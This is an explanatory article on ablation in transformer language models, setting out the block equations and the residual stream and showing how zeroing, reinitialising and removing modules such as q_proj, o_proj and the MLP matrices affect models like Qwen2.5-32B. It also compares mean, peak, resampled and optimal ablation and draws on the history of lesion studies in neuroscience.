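# Ablating transformer modules to locate language-model abilities: zeroing, reinitialising and removing layers

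## What a transformer block computes and what it means to ablate part of it

Ablation means disabling a component of a trained neural network and observing how the network's output changes. Researchers use it to find out which parts of a model an ability depends on. The component can be as small as one artificial neuron or as large as a whole layer. In a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the ability may be recalling a fact, solving a maths problem or keeping up a conversation. There are several ways to disable a component, and some do much more harm than others because of the arithmetic the model carries out for each word.

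### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 runs, and a damaged component can do harm in every one.

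Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, each vector has 5,120 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B), which have the same structure but different weights. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

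### The residual stream

Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write it out as a sum. For a model with 64 blocks, where x₀ is the token's initial vector, a the attention updates and m the MLP updates, it comes to:

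```
x_final = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₆₄ + m₆₄
```

This sum is why it makes sense to disable part of a transformer. In a plain chain of layers, a layer that output only zeros would wipe out everything before it. In a transformer, disabling one part removes one of the sum's 129 terms, and the rest of the stream continues to the next block. Even a model without any blocks would still have a path from the initial vector to the output. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model could only guess the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

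The model computes each update from the current residual stream, so removing or corrupting an early update also changes the later ones.

### The equations of one block

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, two computer scientists at Nanjing University, give the core formulas for attention and the MLP but omit the additions to the stream and the normalisation steps for simplicity. Both matter for following damage through a model. With them put back, one block of a model like Qwen2.5 computes the following for the token at position t, whose stream vector is x:

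```
u  = Norm(x)
q  = W_q u      k = W_k u      v = W_v u
a  = W_o [ softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v ]
x′ = x + a

u′ = Norm(x′)
m  = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate u′) ⊙ W_up u′ ]
x″ = x′ + m
```

The vector x″ is the input to the next block.

In the attention line, k and v stand for the keys and values of all positions up to and including t. Vaswani and colleagues mask later positions so that a prediction can depend only on the text so far. The model takes the dot product of the query at position t with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query, to keep the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the values is then multiplied by W_o.

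All of this happens in several "heads" at once. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads for queries and 8 for keys and values, so that five query heads share each set of keys and values. W_o merges the results of the 40 heads into one update. (The equations leave out two details of Qwen2.5: small constant vectors, or biases, that the model adds to q, k and v, and a rotation of q and k that encodes word order.)

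In the MLP line, ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones. One expanded copy of the input therefore scales the other. Shazeer (2020) introduced this design, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and found that it predicted missing text slightly better than the older two-matrix MLP at equal size. He offered no explanation for the success of this and similar designs, attributing it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that SwiGLU has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3. There is still little theory to explain why it works. No one designed gate_proj to do a particular job in conversation, so disabling it is one way to learn what it contributes.

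Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Qwen2.5 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared this with normalising only the copy that enters each part, as in the equations above, plus one final normalisation before the prediction. They found the second arrangement easier to train, and Qwen2.5 uses it.

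The stream passes from block to block as a pure sum, so old information gets through intact. But every part receives its input normalised to a standard size, so the influence of any one update depends on how large it is relative to the rest of the stream. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it mostly amounts to rescaling, but an ablation changes the input. Removing a large update from the stream gives the remaining terms more weight in later blocks, and adding a large random vector gives them less.

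### The seven matrices

Software for running these models gives each matrix a name ending in "proj", for projection. The sizes below follow from the published dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Matrix | Weights per block | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj (W_q) | 26 million | Computes the query, which the model compares with the keys of the current and earlier tokens |
| k_proj (W_k) | 5 million | Computes the key, against which the model compares queries |
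| v_proj (W_v) | 5 million | Computes the value, the content that attention passes between tokens |
| o_proj (W_o) | 26 million | Merges the output of all heads into the update that attention adds to the stream |
| gate_proj (W_gate) | 142 million | Expands the input to 27,648 numbers which, after SiLU, scale the output of up_proj |
| up_proj (W_up) | 142 million | Expands the same input to another 27,648 numbers |
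| down_proj (W_down) | 142 million | Compresses the product of the two back to 5,120 numbers, the update that the MLP adds to the stream |

The three MLP matrices hold about 87% of a block's weights, and gate_proj alone is 27 times the size of k_proj. Ablating one matrix can therefore destroy many more weights than ablating another.

The matrices also differ in their position relative to the stream. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) classes q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, gate_proj and up_proj as read matrices, because they take their input from the stream, and o_proj and down_proj as output matrices. Damage to an output matrix affects the stream directly, while damage to a read matrix can reach it only through the intact output matrix that follows.

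Elhage and colleagues stress that, within attention, the queries and keys determine which tokens information comes from, while the values and the output projection determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. Damage to q_proj or k_proj therefore sends intact content from the wrong tokens, whereas damage to v_proj or o_proj corrupts the content but doesn't change which tokens the block draws it from.

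### From brain lesions to ablated networks

The term "ablation" and the method both come from the study of the brain. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that language and personality traits each had their own region of the cerebrum. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested this by removing parts of animals' brains. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, while animals without a cerebrum lost motor function and judgment. Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum, but his instruments were too crude for precise cuts, so his conclusion may partly reflect how much tissue he removed. Later in the nineteenth century, Paul Broca found that patients who had lost their speech had damage in one area of the left frontal lobe.

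The best-known modern case is the patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied after surgeons had removed most of his hippocampus. He could no longer form new memories, so the researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* counts this causal link between damage and deficit as the method's main strength. Its weakness is that a patient may have had other impairments before the lesion. Artificial networks avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the damage. Other problems remain, however. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, deficits often do not map onto single brain regions, and damage outside the hippocampus can also cause amnesia.

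Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) later made the parallel with neuroscience explicit and damaged two image-recognition networks to study how they organise what they have learned. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), older experiments of this kind had found "graceful degradation", meaning that a damaged network tends to get worse gradually, much as a brain does.

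Machine-learning researchers also use "ablation study" more loosely, often for a comparison that shows how much better a system performs with a newly added module than without it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that such studies often serve to justify a design choice. They often involve training the system twice. Ablating a trained model involves no retraining, so the remaining parts keep the weights they learned alongside the missing part.

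Pruning is more similar to ablation. Engineers prune a model by removing the parts that seem to matter least, which saves memory and computation, and they often retrain it afterwards to recover lost accuracy. They want the model's behaviour to stay the same, whereas an ablation can be informative whether or not the behaviour changes. Deleting a model's twentieth layer has the same effect on its computation whatever the reason for deleting it, so pruning results are usable evidence about ablation. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* considers the two too different in purpose for meaningful comparison, which seems too strict. Pruning results do need careful interpretation, because engineers who prune look for parts that a model can spare.

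### The inference and the three methods

Shao and Wu state the reasoning behind their own ablations as an explicit assumption. If a model with a destroyed module can still produce meaningful sentences that fit the conversation, the module is probably not important for conversation. If it no longer can, the module is important. The second half is shakier than the first, since a model may also fail because the damage upset parts that were working normally. They use three methods:

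- Zeroing sets every parameter of a module to 0.
- Reinitialising replaces a module's trained parameters with new random numbers, which Shao and Wu draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
- Removing deletes a whole block, so that the stream passes from the block before it to the block after it unchanged.

Zeroing, reinitialising and removing layers all alter the model itself, so the damage affects every token of every prompt. Many other studies leave the weights unchanged and overwrite a component's output while the model runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual replacements: zeros, the component's average output, its normal output plus random noise, or its output on a different input. Zeros are the simplest choice, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that they can cause disruptions that never occur in the intact model. This concern also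 applies to zeroed weights, and even more to random ones.

Shao and Wu tried all three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, destroying either one kind of matrix at a time or the entire layer in blocks 5 to 30. They graded the model's reply as nonsense (I), fluent but off-topic (II), fitting the context (III) or reasoning correctly (IV). The model could still hold a conversation after o_proj was destroyed, but not after any of the MLP matrices was. They therefore conjecture that reasoning depends mainly on o_proj and conversation on the other modules.

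## Zeroing: what happens when each matrix is set to zero

The block equations show that zeroing any one of a block's seven matrices has one of three effects. Zeroing q_proj or k_proj makes each token take a plain average over itself and all earlier tokens. Zeroing v_proj or o_proj switches attention off, and zeroing any of the three MLP matrices switches the MLP off.

### From seven matrices to three interventions

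The MLP is the simpler case. Its update is m = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate u′) ⊙ W_up u′ ]. If W_down is zero, the update is zero whatever the bracket contains. If W_up is zero, the product in the bracket is zero. Zeroing W_gate has the same effect because SiLU(0) = 0 / (1 + e⁰) = 0. In all three cases, the MLP leaves the stream unchanged. The result for W_gate depends on the use of SiLU. Some earlier gated designs used a sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero, so zeroing W_gate would only halve W_up u′.

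In attention, the update a is W_o times a weighted average of the values. Setting W_o to zero gives a = 0, and so does setting W_v to zero, because every value is then zero and so is their average.

Zeroing q_proj is different. The query becomes the zero vector, and its dot product with every key is 0. (Qwen2.5's rotation changes nothing here, since a rotated zero vector is still zero.) Softmax turns t equal scores into t equal weights of 1/t. Zeroing k_proj gives the same scores, because now every key is zero. Both therefore lead to:

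```
a = W_o · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_t) / t
```

Shao and Wu remark that zeroing a module is often equivalent to setting its output to zero. This is true of q_proj and k_proj too, but attention still operates when the queries or keys are zero, though it is no longer selective.

| Zeroed matrix | Attention update | MLP update |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj or k_proj | W_o times the plain average of the values | Computed as usual |
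| v_proj or o_proj | Zero | Computed as usual |
| gate_proj, up_proj or down_proj | Computed as usual | Zero |

Damaged models in the same row of this table carry out the same computation, so they assign the same probabilities to every next token. Shao and Wu's seven zeroing results therefore amount to three observations, and the output levels they report are the same within each row.

With q_proj or k_proj set to zero, each attention head takes a plain average of the values available to it. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its attention update doesn't change. By the thousandth token, each value has a weight of 0.001, so the average barely changes from one token to the next and all late tokens receive almost the same update. The average also ignores the order of the values. Since five query heads in Qwen2.5-32B share each set of values, the 40 heads now produce only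 eight different results.

The reduction to three holds only if every weight in the matrix is zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroed a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one matrix in one layer at a time. It used five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, which have no biases in these projections, and scored their text for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairments that can follow brain damage. Damaging q_proj had effects similar to damaging k_proj, and damaging v_proj had effects similar to damaging o_proj. The paper speculates that this mirrors the division between choosing which tokens to attend to and carrying their content. Only the partial lesions can count as evidence for this, because the algebra guarantees the match when the whole matrix is zeroed.

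In the same study, among the MLP matrices, damage to down_proj caused the most symptoms. Completely zeroing any one of the three matrices has the same effect as zeroing either of the others, so the difference should come from the partial lesions. Model size also matters, since ablation in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms.

### A three-token example

Suppose a single attention head processes a text of three tokens, with value vectors v₁ = (6, 0), v₂ = (0, 3) and v₃ = (0, 6). The third token's query gives scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For simplicity, let W_o pass its input through unchanged and let the third token's stream vector be (1, 1).

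| | Trained | q_proj or k_proj zeroed | v_proj or o_proj zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Update a | (4.8, 0.9) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Stream x′ = x + a | (5.8, 1.9) | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Input to the MLP after normalisation | (1.34, 0.44) | (0.85, 1.13) | (1, 1) |

The averaged update is closer to the trained update than no update is, at a distance of 3.5 rather than 4.9, but it favours the second entry while the trained update favours the first. If later blocks treat the two entries as evidence for different continuations, averaging points them towards the wrong one, whereas leaving out attention keeps the two entries balanced.

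Trained heads are also far from averaging tokens equally. Many put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, using 300 40-token passages of ordinary language, maths and code. Across layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56% of their attention on average, compared with about 3% if the weights were equal.

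*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes how v_proj maps the sink token to a value close to zero, so that a head attending to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Zeroing v_proj or o_proj therefore changes such a head's output very little. Zeroing q_proj or k_proj prevents the head from singling out the sink, so it adds a blend of every token's content at every position. This may partly explain why Shao and Wu's model could still converse when attention was absent but not when it was averaged.

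### What changes if the biases stay

The biases on q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, which the block equations leave out, date from Qwen's first generation of models. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), their purpose was to improve extrapolation to texts longer than those in training. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.qwen2._component_builders* shows the same biases in Qwen2, whose architecture Qwen2.5 keeps. Neither model has biases on o_proj or the three MLP matrices. Qwen2.5-32B has 7,168 bias values per block, compared with almost 490 million weights.

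Shao and Wu's definition of zeroing covers the biases too, so the three-way reduction applies to their experiment as they describe it. It is an easy detail to get wrong, however. PyTorch, the software library in which researchers usually load these models, stores a projection's matrix and its bias separately. Code that zeroes only the matrix runs a different experiment:

- With q_proj's matrix at zero, every token's query is the bias b_q. Its dot product with the keys still varies from key to key, so attention remains selective. But every token now looks for the same thing.
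- With k_proj's matrix at zero, every key is the bias b_k. In a model without rotation all scores would still be equal and the plain average would survive. In Qwen2.5 the rotation turns b_k by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention can tell tokens apart by where they are but not by what they contain.
- With v_proj's matrix at zero, every value is the bias b_v. The attention weights sum to 1, so their weighted average is b_v again, and the update is W_o b_v. *BEFT* (2025) derives this property in the course of comparing biases for fine-tuning. Attention then adds one fixed vector to every token of every prompt.

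Zeroing a matrix's bias along with its weights may make a large difference. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports key biases as large as 402 in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set only the query biases of GPT-2 to zero, the share of attention on the first token dropped from 56% to 25%. So a replication of Shao and Wu's zeroing on q_proj, k_proj or v_proj should state whether the biases were also zeroed.

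### Lost information and unfamiliar activations

A model can fail after zeroing for two reasons, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Only deletion shows that the module mattered, because it means the module's output carried information that later parts of the model needed about this particular prompt. Spoofing means that the replacement value itself does harm. It may make the model treat the prompt like a different prompt, or it may combine with the intact activations in a way that never occurred in training, so that the output of later blocks can become incoherent.

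With the averaged attention in the example above, the third token no longer attends to the first more than to the others, which is deletion, and it receives a strong signal in the second entry, which is spoofing.

Zeroing a component's output can still cause spoofing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". If an MLP adds roughly the same vector to the stream for every prompt, the later blocks were trained with that vector present, so removing it gives them input as unfamiliar as adding an unexpected vector would.

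*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this precise by splitting a head's output into two terms:

```
output(prompt) = μ + δ(prompt)
```

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ is the deviation from it on the current prompt. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation, which replaces the output with μ, removes only δ. Since μ doesn't depend on the prompt, removing it deletes no information about the prompt, so any extra damage this causes is spoofing.

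The choice between zeroing a unit and setting it to its mean activation, μ, matters more when μ is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each grammatical phenomenon, the experiment disabled the 1% of units that responded most to it, once with zeros and once with means, and measured the loss in accuracy. The two sets of losses had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were around 0.0001 or less. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. Researchers can therefore measure a model's average activations first to find out whether zero is a reasonable substitute for the mean.

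### Mean, resampled and peak values

Besides zero and the mean, researchers replace a component's output with a resampled value, its output on some other input. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, added a fourth option, the peak, which is roughly a neuron's most common activation. To find it, they sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. They hypothesised that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, so replacing its activation with that value should disturb the rest of the model least.

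They compared the four options on individual entries of the vector that goes into o_proj. (Zeroing all of these entries has the same effect as zeroing v_proj or o_proj.) They disabled randomly chosen entries in steps of 10% until none were left, with three different random selections. For language models they measured how often the model's top prediction for a token was correct over 100,000 tokens of text. These are the results for Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023:

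| Replacement | Correct with 50% disabled | Correct with 90% disabled |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Resampled from random characters | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| Resampled from random tokens | 26.1% | 7.4% |
| Resampled from generated text | 17.9% | 4.1% |

All of these replacements erase the disabled entries' information about the current text. The extra 20 to 30 points lost with resampling at the halfway mark must therefore come from the unrelated content it inserts. Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from random or freely generated text, which is harsher than the usual practice of resampling from a similar prompt. The three constants (zero, mean and peak) cause similar losses at the halfway mark, from about 9 to 12 points. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute this similarity to most of these entries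 clustering symmetrically around zero, where the three values nearly coincide.

The ranking didn't hold in every model. In RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, the peak value was best with half the entries disabled (52.6% correct against 48.7% for zero) but the worst of the three constants with 90% disabled (6.4% against 11.2%). In an image-recognition model, the three didn't differ significantly. The 2024 results therefore give a clear reason to avoid unrelated resampling when the aim is to isolate lost information, but only a weak reason to prefer one constant over another.

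### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson take the search for a good constant to its conclusion. Their question is how well the model could have done without the component, so they choose the constant that does the least damage:

```
a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L( M(x with the component's output set to a), M(x) )
```

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for prompt x, and L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from it. There is no formula for a*, so the constant starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, while the model's weights stay fixed.

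No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. By definition, no other constant does less. A random draw can't do less either, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants. Zero, the mean and resampled values all delete the same information as a*, so any extra damage they cause is spoofing.

To measure that excess, Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2-small one at a time while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component.

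That figure probably doesn't carry over to newer models. In the comparison of grammatical units above, replacing outputs with zeros and replacing them with means gave the most different results in GPT-2, so its components' outputs are unusually far from zero. The test also covers only one narrow task. Still, a large drop after zeroing can come from a component that contributed little information.

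Besides affecting the size of the drop, zeroing may misidentify the most important components, at least in GPT-2. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt with different names. Counterfactual ablation disturbs the model little, but it only works for tasks where such paired prompts exist. Optimal ablation agreed with it best, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zeroing.

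Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since every possible constant may convey some information to the rest of the model. It also needs a separate search for each component and each task. Because the search adapts the constant to the damaged model, the result is a lower bound on the harm and doesn't describe what happens when the component disappears.

### Where zeros overstate and where they flatter

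More recent comparisons on larger models suggest that zeroing is often good enough to find components whose loss ruins a particular skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the test. General performance fell by 1.0% either way. Roll and colleagues repeated their lesions, setting each weight to its matrix's average instead of zero, and found similar results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average weight of a trained matrix is typically close to zero.

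*Thinking Sparks!* used zeros because the versions of mean ablation that were feasible in that study often failed to tell groups of heads apart. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

Zeros can also make the damage look too small. Some experiments keep only a circuit, a small set of components thought to account for a prediction, and disable everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the prediction survived this in 33% of cases when zeros replaced the other components, but in only 3% when resampled values did. Most of what the model adds to the stream at a given position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those contributions, so the token can score higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to low-resource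 languages, found more variable results with zeros than with means. It also warns that good performance after zeroing can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering.

Shao and Wu zeroed o_proj in blocks 5 to 30, which deletes 26 attention updates from the stream, including their average contributions and any counteracting effect on other modules' outputs. A gentler version would be easy to build by adding a bias equal to each module's average output, or to its optimal constant, which requires storing 26 vectors of 5,120 numbers. Shao and Wu didn't try this, so their zeroing results can't show whether a conversation fails because information is missing or because the later blocks receive a stream unlike any in training.

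## Reinitialising: why random weights usually do more harm than zeros

A zeroed o_proj adds nothing to the residual stream, while one filled with random numbers still adds a vector for every token, and that vector is unrelated to what the model learned. However, the best-known experiments with random weights compared two kinds of random weights with each other, not with zeros.

### Old random values and new ones

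In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image-recognition networks and then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, without retraining. They either restored the exact random values the layer had before training ("re-initialization") or drew new ones from the same distribution ("re-randomization").

These names are easy to confuse when comparing papers. Shao and Wu's "ReInit" draws new random values, so it is what Zhang and colleagues call re-randomization. "Resetting" is a clearer name for restoring the original starting values, with "reinitialising" kept for new draws. Shao and Wu also use a standard deviation of 0.02 for every matrix, whereas Zhang and colleagues use each layer's own starting distribution, which depends on the layer's type and size.

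The two replacements can have very different results. Zhang and colleagues first tested a small network with three fully connected layers of 256 units and a final classifier, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Reinitialising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, while resetting did serious harm only in the first layer. They call a layer "ambient" if the change barely harms the network's performance and "critical" if it does serious harm. The journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

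Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measured the contrast in 100 somewhat larger MNIST networks, whose accuracy averaged 96.8%. Resetting the first layer lowered accuracy by 39.9 percentage points, and resetting any other layer lowered it by between 1.4 and 7.0. Reinitialising any one layer lowered it by about 87 points, to roughly the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

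Both replacements are random and contain nothing from the training data. But training adjusts the initial values, so the trained layer may still resemble them. According to the 2022 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, robust layers often hardly change during training. The distance a layer has moved is not the whole explanation, since in the MNIST networks it had no obvious relation to how well the layer survived a reset. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave newly drawn weights the signs of the initial ones, and the resulting networks did better than those with ordinary reinitialised layers. This suggests that some of what a reset preserves is the pattern of positive and negative weights.

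### Why skip connections help

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two families of deeper image networks. VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers, behaved much like the MNIST network, with sensitive early layers and later layers that survived resetting. ResNets are built from residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input through a "skip connection", as the parts of a transformer block do. Their critical layers were spread through the network, and a block that survived resetting usually survived reinitialising too. The final classifier, which has no skip connection, survived resetting but not reinitialising.

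Zhang and colleagues suggest that some residual blocks tolerate randomisation because the skip connection carries the input past them intact, and this input is so much larger than the block's own contribution that noise in the contribution hardly matters. But in smaller ResNets, many blocks that tolerated randomisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, were sensitive to it on the harder ImageNet dataset.

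A network that tolerates reinitialising any one of several blocks may not tolerate reinitialising them all at once. When Zhang and colleagues randomised or reset all the individually robust blocks of a 152-layer ResNet together, the network performed badly, though with a better choice of blocks they could reset about half the layers jointly. Shao and Wu reinitialised a module in 26 consecutive blocks, so single-layer experiments probably understate the damage in their setting.

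*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (Zhou, Guliani and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to speech recognition, using Conformers, which are transformers with added convolution layers, in three sizes from 10 to 119 million parameters. Resetting a layer typically gave slightly fewer transcription errors than reinitialising it, but the pattern across layers was similar. Larger models had more ambient layers, and in the largest model several layers were ambient in all five training runs. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of examples, made the models more fragile than group normalisation, which uses only the current example.

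Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Mason-Williams and colleagues reinitialised one matrix in one layer at a time and measured how often the model still predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly. They also measured the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT). Each figure in the table is an average over layers.

| Model | Intact | Queries, keys and values | Attention output | First MLP matrix | Second MLP matrix |
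|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-2-Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| ViT | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 52.8% | 71.8% |

Reinitialising a single matrix does far less harm here than in the MNIST networks. The first MLP matrix did the most damage in all four models, though the margin is small in GPT-2.

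Resetting requires a copy of the untrained weights, which was available only for Pythia-1B. In that model, resetting preserved between 0.1 and 1.0 points more accuracy than reinitialising, depending on the matrix. Mason-Williams and colleagues call the difference meaningful, but it is far smaller than the gap in the MNIST networks. This may be because little of the starting values remains after a language model's much longer training.

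None of these experiments included zeroing. Shao and Wu did compare zeros with new random values, and they state that reinitialising does more damage because it sends noise into the next block, where the noise quickly grows. Their results offer limited support for this, since the two methods gave different output levels for only one of the seven matrices. For most of the matrices, though, a short calculation shows the first step of their argument, that reinitialising sends noise into the next block.

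### The error in a single module

Let x be the vector that enters a matrix and a the output that the trained matrix would produce. Zeroing replaces a with the zero vector. Reinitialising replaces it with Rx, where R is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squared distance from the trained output is then:

```
Zeroed:         ‖0 − a‖²  = ‖a‖²
Reinitialised:  ‖Rx − a‖² = ‖a‖² − 2 a·Rx + ‖Rx‖²
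```

The middle term is zero on average. The entries of R are drawn without regard to a, so Rx is as likely to point away from a as towards it. To find the average of the last term, take one entry of Rx. It is a sum of random weights multiplied by the entries of x, and its variance is σ²‖x‖². The output has d_out such entries, so:

```
Average error after reinitialising = ‖a‖² + σ² · d_out · ‖x‖²
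```

Both methods lose the trained output, which accounts for ‖a‖². Reinitialising also adds the second term, which is noise. As σ shrinks to zero, the noise disappears and reinitialising becomes zeroing. The experimenter's choice of σ therefore partly determines how much worse reinitialising looks. With σ = 0.002 instead of 0.02, the noise term would be a hundred times smaller.

The middle term also explains why resetting can do much less damage. If the old weights still resemble the trained ones, their output tends to point in the same direction as a. The middle term then reduces the error, possibly by more than the last term increases it.

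Random numbers can be fairly harmless if they preserve enough of the trained pattern. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct in which groups of weights share a single value. Replacing the shared values in one early layer with random numbers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 9 to 2,260. When the random numbers were assigned in the original order, with the largest replacing the largest shared value and the smallest replacing the smallest, perplexity rose only to 11.3.

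Reinitialising gives a larger error of this kind than zeroing for almost every random draw, not just on average. It gives a smaller error only if 2a·Rx is larger than ‖Rx‖². For an output with 5,120 entries and noise as large as the trained output, a·Rx would have to be about 36 standard deviations above its average. If the noise were only a tenth as large, a·Rx would still have to be 3.6 standard deviations above its average.

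The effect on the model's final output can vary much more, because it also depends on the direction of the noise and on how later layers process it. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) reports an experiment that randomised single layers and scored the change in the model's predictions from 0% to 100%. For a few layers the standard error was as high as 45%, so the reported scores are averages over three draws. A replication of Shao and Wu's experiment should also use several draws.

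### Which matrices the calculation covers

The formula applies directly to o_proj and down_proj, whose output is the update that the model adds to the stream. With v_proj and up_proj, the noise passes through another trained matrix before it reaches the stream:

```
v_proj reinitialised:   a = W_o [ attention weights × R u ]
up_proj reinitialised:  m = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate u′) ⊙ R u′ ]
```

The size of the noise now also depends on W_o or W_down, so the second term of the formula changes, but zeroing still causes less error on average. In both lines, flipping the sign of R flips the sign of the update. Since R and −R are equally likely, the random updates average to zero, and the middle term disappears as before. The same is true if v_proj's bias is also random, because flipping its sign along with R's still flips the update.

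This reasoning fails for q_proj, k_proj and gate_proj, because their outputs pass through softmax or SiLU. For example, flipping every sign in a random q_proj gives the most attention to the tokens that previously got the least, instead of flipping the attention update. Zeroing q_proj or k_proj also has a different effect, producing a plain average of the values instead of no update.

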